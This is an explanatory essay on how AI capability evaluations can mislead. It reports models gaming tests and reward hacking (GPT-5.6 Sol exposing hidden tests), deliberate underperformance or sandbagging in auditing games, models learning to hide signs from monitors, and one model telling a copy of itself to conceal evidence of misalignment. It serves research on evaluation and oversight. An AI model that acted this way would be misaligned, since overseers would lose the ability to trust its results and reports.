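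Replacing loose instructions with strict ones cut GPT-5's pass rate on contradictory tests from 92% to 1% on the short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the software repairs. Letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help cut the rate on the repairs to 9%, but this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These results show that a set of tests has no single error rate. The same tests let through many false successes from one model and few from another, and changing the prompt could greatly reduce the number from the same model. The percentages aren't estimates of how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution is available. Zhong and colleagues also didn't train the models on the altered tests, so the results don't show how much more the models would cheat if they were rewarded for passing them.

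### How many hours can GPT-5.6 Sol work?

In October 2025, METR released MALT, a collection of 10,919 records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. It contains 103 cases in which a model bypassed or ignored the constraints of a task without anyone prompting it to. In one, a model had to make a training script run faster. It skipped the training and put a link to the original model where the trained one should have been.

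It's tempting to divide 103 by 10,919 and conclude that models cheat about 1% of the time, but METR warns against reading the counts as base rates. Its staff found the cases by looking for odd scores and suspicious keywords, with some help from automatic classification. The collection also includes 1,505 runs in which METR had told the model to misbehave. (METR looked for natural cases of sandbagging too and didn't find any, though 32 runs show models giving up early with plenty of resources left.)

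METR also tested how well other models could spot the cheating. The best ones caught 80% to 90% of the cheating runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. If ten runs in 1,000 involved cheating, such a monitor would catch eight or nine of them and also flag about 50 honest runs, so someone would still have to read the flagged runs.

By June 2026, cheating was common enough to make METR's (2026) estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly meaningless. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the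 expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Its standard practice is to count a cheat as a failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model did the task. But this may underestimate what the model could do, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. Counting cheats as successes may overestimate it. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. To find out what the model could do, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. Instead it relied on other test results and the long-term trend to judge that the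 model wasn't far beyond its competitors.

### Checks that reject correct work

Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 found many errors of the opposite kind. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers a set of 500 software repairs that experts had already screened for unfair tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), which is at least 16% of the whole set.

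In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For instance, one set of tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a working repair that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

Some models passed even the tests that rejected good work. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning shows that it passed by remembering the required name from the project's release notes.

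OpenAI had recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice after a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. A model with that score fails about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 identified in the first review.

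Some of these passes occurred because the tests let incomplete repairs through, which engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

A check that rejects correct work lowers a model's score and also removes the signal that elicitation depends on. Suppose a model that rarely shows an ability makes 64 attempts, and the checker rejects the only successful one because of a function name. The model then learns nothing from the one time it showed the ability.

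*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) says that simple rules for comparing answers mark many valid ones wrong, particularly in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct.

Models can often learn to avoid a false rejection if *some* correct answers still pass. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker reject everything written in English, a Qwen model learned to do its sums in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. But if a checker rejects every correct answer, a model can earn a reward only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues deliberately built such tasks for ImpossibleBench to measure cheating. Training on a problem whose tests accidentally reject every correct repair would reward the same behaviour.

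### Properties of an output and properties of a model

A proof's validity depends on the proof and not on who wrote it, so people can in principle check it by examining the proof. But "this model is honest" and "this model is trying its best" are claims about the model, and they cover what it would do on other tasks, including when nobody checks.

Suppose people want a model to look for its own mistakes, so they reward every answer that ends with a list of possible errors. A model that searches carefully will earn the reward, but so will one that lists two harmless errors at the end of everything it writes. Because both earn the same reward, training does not favor the careful search, which also takes more work. People could plant errors and check whether the list includes them, but this would help only with the kinds of error they thought to plant.

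Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for correct answers. Two cases can share the same checker even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The checker gives the same scores in both, so training produces the same records with the same probabilities. People can't determine which case they are in by analyzing those records or collecting more scores from the same checker. The same reasoning applies to an honest model and a dishonest one that behave alike whenever anyone checks.

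Rewarding the sign of a property may also produce the property itself. If honest reporting is the easiest way for a model to earn its reward across a wide range of tasks, training may well make the model honest. But people can't tell from the rewarded outputs whether it did.

Ability is easier to establish, because one real success shows that the model can do the task. It also shows that the model tried hard enough on that occasion, but not that it will try on the next task. Carlsmith's hypothesis needs only what such a success shows, since it is about getting a model to do particular tasks that people can check. It can't provide a way to reward "trying your best" directly and then trust the model on everything else.

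Some models trained against a monitor have learned to hide the signs it checks for while continuing to misbehave. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models against the reasoning they write out before answering. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

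### Repairs and their limits

**Held-out checks** are tests that play no part in the reward. *SpecBench* (2026) uses them on 30 large programming tasks, from file readers to operating system kernels. In a database task, the visible tests try each kind of query separately, and the held-out tests combine them. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking by the difference between the two pass rates.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program may pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an honest mistake. The paper counts a program as a hack only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that couldn't work in general. Held-out checks also become less reliable if developers keep adjusting the training until the held-out score looks good, because they are then selecting for that score as well. A fault that both sets of tests share will never show up as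 a difference in scores.

**Testing the checker before training** can take little effort. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes feeding a checker large numbers of unusual outputs to see what it wrongly accepts. Zhang found that 16 attempts per task from the untrained model were enough to predict fairly well which tasks would later produce false successes. Neither method is guaranteed to find a trick that the model first discovers during training.

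**Stronger checkers** help less than their accuracy suggests. In one study in *Checking the Checkers*, a checker that was far better at classifying answers improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another, researchers retrained judges on the meaningless phrases that had fooled them, which prevented all eight collapses they had seen. But a new search found phrases that still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time, and training a model performs the same kind of search even when no one intends it to.

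People can also use a perfect but expensive checker for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues found that using one every tenth step prevented most of the harm from milder faults. To prevent a collapse, they needed it every second step, and even then the model usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. Moya and colleagues similarly use human audits of some accepted answers. Their method lowers the rate of false successes only if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the faulty reward.

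**Formal proofs** don't show that people chose the right statement to prove. Suppose people want a program that sorts lists, and they ask for a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is short. The statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, but a proof verifier won't detect that omission. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit of five sets of formal problems that reported 4,833 possible faults, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

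How much a wrong statement matters depends on the purpose of the training. AlphaProof still learned from badly translated problems, but a valid proof about the empty list doesn't help someone who needs a working sorting program.

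## What a failed attempt at elicitation shows

If a model succeeds once at the task it is being trained on, and the checker makes no mistakes, then the model can do the task, although the training may have taught it how. If the model never succeeds, we learn much less, because it may lack the ability or the training may have failed to bring the ability out, as could have happened in the seven test cases discussed earlier.

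A failed attempt at elicitation is evidence that the model lacks the ability. The strength of that evidence depends on the detection rate, which is the chance that the same effort would have succeeded if the model had the ability.

As an illustration, suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model can do a task, and let *d* be the detection rate. If the training fails, that chance falls to

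0.3 × (1 − *d*) ÷ (0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.7).

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has an ability it does not show. If training brings out a real ability 90% of the time, a failed attempt lowers that chance to about 4%. If training works only 40% of the time, a failed attempt lowers it to about 20%, and the evaluators haven't learned much.

Trying a second method helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If a model has a 30% chance of having an ability, and two independent methods that each find 40% of real abilities both fail, the chance drops to about 13%. But if both methods require the model to succeed by chance at least once, and it never does, the second failure may add no evidence.

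An average detection rate can also be misleading. Suppose the 30% chance that the model has the ability is made up of a 27% chance that it has it and isn't resisting, and a 3% chance that it is deliberately hiding it. The training reveals the ability 95% of the time if the model isn't resisting, but only 10% if it is. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 30% to 5.5%. But the chance that it is deliberately hiding the ability rises slightly, from 3% to 3.6%, because the failure mostly rules out an ability that the model isn't hiding.

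### Why nobody knows the detection rate

To measure how often the training finds a hidden ability, researchers need models that they know have it. If people can do the task, researchers can teach it to a model, hide the ability and try to bring it back out. If nobody can do the task, researchers have only naturally occurring cases in which some method found the ability. These cases leave out any ability that every method missed, so the measured detection rate would look high whatever the true rate was.

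Evaluators can estimate the detection rate from models whose abilities were hidden on purpose, but the estimate is less precise than it looks. Fine-tuning worked on all eleven of the password-locked models in Le and colleagues' main comparison. Even if those eleven were a random sample of all models with hidden abilities, evaluators could conclude with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above 76%. At 76%, a failure in the illustration would still leave about a 9% chance that the model has the ability. But the eleven aren't a random sample, since they all have the same kind of lock and the questions have known answers.

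### What each kind of test has to assume

Evaluators who can't measure a detection rate can still ask what must be true of the model for them to trust a failed attempt at elicitation. Hubinger classified evaluations by these conditions in 2023.

| Evaluation | What evaluators do | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test without fine-tuning | Give the model the task and look at the result | The model isn't gaming the evaluation |
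| Fine-tuning with RL | Reward success on the task, then test | The model isn't exploration hacking |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Split a set of examples at random, train on one part and test on the other | The model isn't gradient hacking |
| Understanding-based evaluation | Judge how well people understand the model's internal workings | Hubinger left this open |

Without fine-tuning, what a failed attempt shows depends on whether the model can recognise a test. Hubinger thinks models will have the advantage, because a cautious one could treat every situation as a test until it saw something evaluators couldn't fake. In an example he takes from Christiano, the model waits to see the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The model could check the factors instantly, but evaluators couldn't produce them. More tests of the same kind can't show that the model isn't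 gaming them, so evaluators need some other reason to believe that it isn't.

With RL, the danger is exploration hacking. Hubinger's remedy, described above, is to add demonstrations that leave the model unsure what people can do. He also gives a case where this fails, in which people train a model to find signs of deception inside other AI systems and then have it examine itself. If the model is deceptive and recognises its own kind of deception, it can infer that people don't know about that kind, because otherwise they would have caught it already, so it can report nothing without much risk. People might then take the lack of reported deception as evidence that the model is honest, even though it had a reason to hide what it found.

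Fine-tuning on examples requires the weakest assumption, because the model doesn't choose what it trains on. To resist, it would have to interfere with gradient descent. For instance, it might commit to failing badly at the training task if it noticed that its goals had changed, so that gradient descent would tend to preserve its original goals. This takes detailed knowledge of how weight changes would affect the model's own thinking. Hubinger expects it to remain difficult until models are well beyond human ability, unless people give a model a database for recording its commitments or let it edit its own weights.

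A commenter pointed out that training on examples can also miss an ability that RL would find. An AI system playing the video game Q*bert once got a very high score by exploiting a bug. Training a model on games played by human experts might never lead it to that bug, but RL could. Hubinger agreed, and said that training on examples tests whether a model can do what people do, while RL tests whether it can find any way to do the task.

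For tasks that people can check but can't do, evaluators usually have no examples and must rely on RL. They also don't know the detection rate for these tasks, so a failed attempt is hardest to interpret on the tasks that Carlsmith's main hypothesis is about.

### Five models, two of them holding back

In the auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, the red team prepared two locked models, Cedar and Oak, and three honest ones. It also gave some of them harmless odd habits to confuse the investigators.

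A blue team then had 160 person-hours to investigate the models without training them, and another 80 with training allowed. To win, it had to estimate at least a 90% chance of sandbagging for both Cedar and Oak, and at most a 50% chance for each honest model. The table shows its overall estimates.

| Model | What it was | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many tests | 25% | 96% |
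| Oak | Held back on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, and much weaker than it seemed | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average. (Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its estimates to meet the winning conditions, so a figure of 49% may not be what anyone believed.)

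Reading the models' answers didn't help much. Cedar imitated a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. After the first phase, the blue team considered it the only model fit to deploy. Yew was a copy of the small Llama model the team used as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing to make it look like it had many more parameters. The team expected more from a model of that size and took its ordinary mistakes for sandbagging.

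Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The team tried instructions, worked examples and Bible verses, expecting a model that was holding back to improve more than an honest one, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did.

Probes did better. A probe is a simple formula that scores a model's activations, in this case for signs of deception. The team built its probes by comparing a model's activations when it played an honest character with those when it played a dishonest one. The probes consistently gave Cedar high scores. But double negatives also produced high scores, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the result.

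Training on a single demonstration was the best method of detection. Cedar improved most on the tests where it had been holding back most. However, Baobab gained ten percentage points on hard science questions after the same training, so the team continued to suspect it. The reference model, which the team knew to be honest, also gained ten points on some reasoning problems.

An honest model can improve because a demonstration shows it the right format, encourages it to reason more carefully or teaches it something. A gain therefore shows that the model can score higher after training, but not why its first score was lower. Suppose five models in 100 hold back, and training produces a large gain in all five and in 20 of the 95 honest ones. If evaluators suspected every model with a large gain, 20 of the 25 suspected models would be honest.

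The team misjudged Oak because of a failed elicitation. It had correctly flagged Oak in the first phase, after a prompt raised Oak's hacking score by eight points. In the second phase, it trained Oak only on reasoning and programming problems, and became less suspicious when Oak's hacking didn't improve. But that training was unlikely to unlock such a selective model, so its failure should hardly have changed the team's estimate.

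Taylor and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. An evaluator who only wants to know how capable a model is can train every model on the test and use the higher score, without working out whether a model that improved had been sandbagging. But for open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct demonstration to train on. Training a reasoning model to imitate another model's answers could also disrupt how it has learned to think. The researchers suggest RL in such cases if people can reliably judge the results. If people can't, they have to hope that training on other tasks carries over, which it did not do with Oak.

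The game doesn't provide the missing detection rate either. It included ten models, five of them from an easier practice round, and only one blue team, so Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate how often these methods would succeed.

### Training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible

The main published example of using RL to estimate the upper limit of a model's danger comes from OpenAI. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model as open weights, which anyone can download and fine-tune. OpenAI can't take back a model released this way, so it needed to know what attackers could turn it into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) therefore trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

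The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good RL software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero.

For biology, the team then used RL to train the model to answer questions using a web browser. Some of the training tasks came from real laboratory protocols in which another model, OpenAI's o3, had inserted errors. The model being trained had to find the errors, and the team could check its answers because they knew where the errors were.

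The team compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold. For biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols.

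For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The team blocked websites that contained solutions. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, which required longer attacks, every model scored 0% unless it got hints. The team also tried fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger model and choosing the best of several possible actions at each step. None of this added more than four percentage points.

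OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of its leaders, decided that the model didn't reach High in either area even after this training.

This result is much better evidence than a low score from the released model would have been. On one of the biology tests, the released model scored zero only because it refused to answer. But Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may still have missed some ability. Their training sets were small and contained no previously unknown security holes in real software. Their tools were basic. More pre-training might also have given the model knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out, and RL can't easily supply missing facts. An attacker could also make more attempts. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional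 ones. That many attempts might be practical against a copy of the software but would probably attract attention on a live system.

The list doesn't include a model hiding its ability on purpose. There is no evidence that gpt-oss did this, but RL alone might not have revealed it. When Ryd and colleagues later trained the same model to underperform, RL on ten verified examples failed to restore its performance. The hacking result is less vulnerable to this problem than the biology result, because the hacking training also used demonstrations from a stronger model, which often restore performance in models trained to underperform.

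The way the model failed doesn't settle whether it was holding back. In the hacking challenges it often mismanaged its time, had trouble with its tools or gave up too soon. Wallace and colleagues reasonably see these as general weaknesses in long tasks. But Oak, which was holding back, did so partly by getting tool commands wrong, and the honest reference model made some similar mistakes.

### How developers treat a negative result

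In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI sets out to measure a model's full capabilities before release. If it finds that a model is sandbagging, it plans either to use an elicitation method that overcomes this or to rely on a cautious upper estimate of how well the model would do if it were not sandbagging. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch blog, quotes the company as regarding any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. OpenAI (2026) said in a separate document on its legal obligations, published in May, that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

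Other developers have similar aims. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies, and its March 2025 edition includes full elicitation among the elements such policies share. METR describes this as an intention not to underestimate a model, which does not specify how much effort a company will make.

An upper estimate is much harder to get than a lower one. A model that solves 20% of the problems on a test can solve at least that many. To say that it can solve at most 40%, evaluators need to know how much their elicitation might have missed, which again depends on the unknown detection rate. They can look at similar models and long-term trends, as METR did when cheating spoiled its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, but this assumes the model is typical.

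Some of a developer's safety findings therefore depend more on elicitation than others. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats Sol and two smaller models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, but finds that none reaches High in AI self-improvement. A model is High in self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Real successes could show that a model had crossed that line, but to conclude that it hasn't, people have to trust that their tests would have revealed the ability. People can at least do research engineering themselves, so OpenAI could test for it using demonstrations as well as reward.

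A developer can also decide in advance to act on uncertainty, without waiting for a successful attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. "Critical" is the level above High, and the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at that level even while a model is still in development. Under such a rule, the 20% chance that the ability was still there in the illustration at the start of this section might be enough to require precautions, even though every attempt to elicit it had failed.

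### Editing activations as a second opinion

A method that works on a model's activations can fail for different reasons than RL does. It doesn't need the model to succeed at a task so that training can reward it, so it might find an ability that RL missed because of exploration hacking. Le and colleagues describe ordinary tests as giving a lower bound on what a model can do, and methods that alter its weights or activations as giving more cautious estimates, closer to an upper bound. These estimates are not a true upper bound, because altering the weights or activations can also miss an ability.

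A short formula describes their edit. Let *h* be the model's activations at one layer, written as a list of numbers, and let *v* be the direction in which examples of honest answering and examples of holding back differ on average, scaled to length 1. Let *t* be the average honest value along that direction. The edit replaces *h* with

*h* + (*t* − *h*·*v*) *v*,

where *h*·*v* is the current value along *v*. This sets one coordinate to its honest value and leaves everything else at that layer unchanged.

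A success with this method is unusually informative. Fine-tuning may teach a model something, but this edit doesn't change the weights and writes the same value for every question, so it can't contain the answers. If a model starts to answer hundreds of different questions correctly, it must already have had the knowledge.

Tan and colleagues tested single-layer edits on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The edits worked in 28 of 33 runs with models that held back because of a prompt, fine-tuning or RL, and the median recovery was 96%. Edits fail at layers that are too early because later layers can restore the signal to hold back, and at layers that are too late because the answer is already fixed.

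None of the single-layer edits worked on circuit-broken models, whose training had disrupted their activations across many layers. Tan and colleagues unlocked these models by inserting the internal values that a password produces. The exact password mattered surprisingly little, but the method still needs a password to copy from, which an evaluator facing an unknown lock doesn't have.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* measures which attention heads tend to vary together across 400 questions, first when a prompt asks the model to answer correctly and then when a prompt gives it a reason to answer wrongly. In all four models studied, heads within the same group became less connected under the second prompt. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more of the missing performance than switching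 off the same number of randomly chosen heads. Switching off those heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was answering honestly.

In all these studies, the researchers planted the sandbagging and knew when each model was being honest. The most natural case may be a small model that Le and colleagues trained with RL to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. It got 85% of questions right without that cue and 4% with it, and the edit recovered 99% of the difference. But prompting, fine-tuning and RL each produced a different direction in the activations, so an evaluator who didn't know why a model was holding back couldn't simply reuse a direction from an earlier study.

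The larger difficulty is finding the honest examples. If a model has never shown an ability under any known condition, evaluators have no honest value to copy. They could use its answers on other subjects instead. This worked when a single lock covered both subjects, but it might not work on a model as selective as Oak. If evaluators then find nothing with the edits, they have a second failed attempt, made with a method whose detection rate is unknown. They also cannot count on better methods to find everything, because people can build models whose hidden behaviour nobody could feasibly recover.
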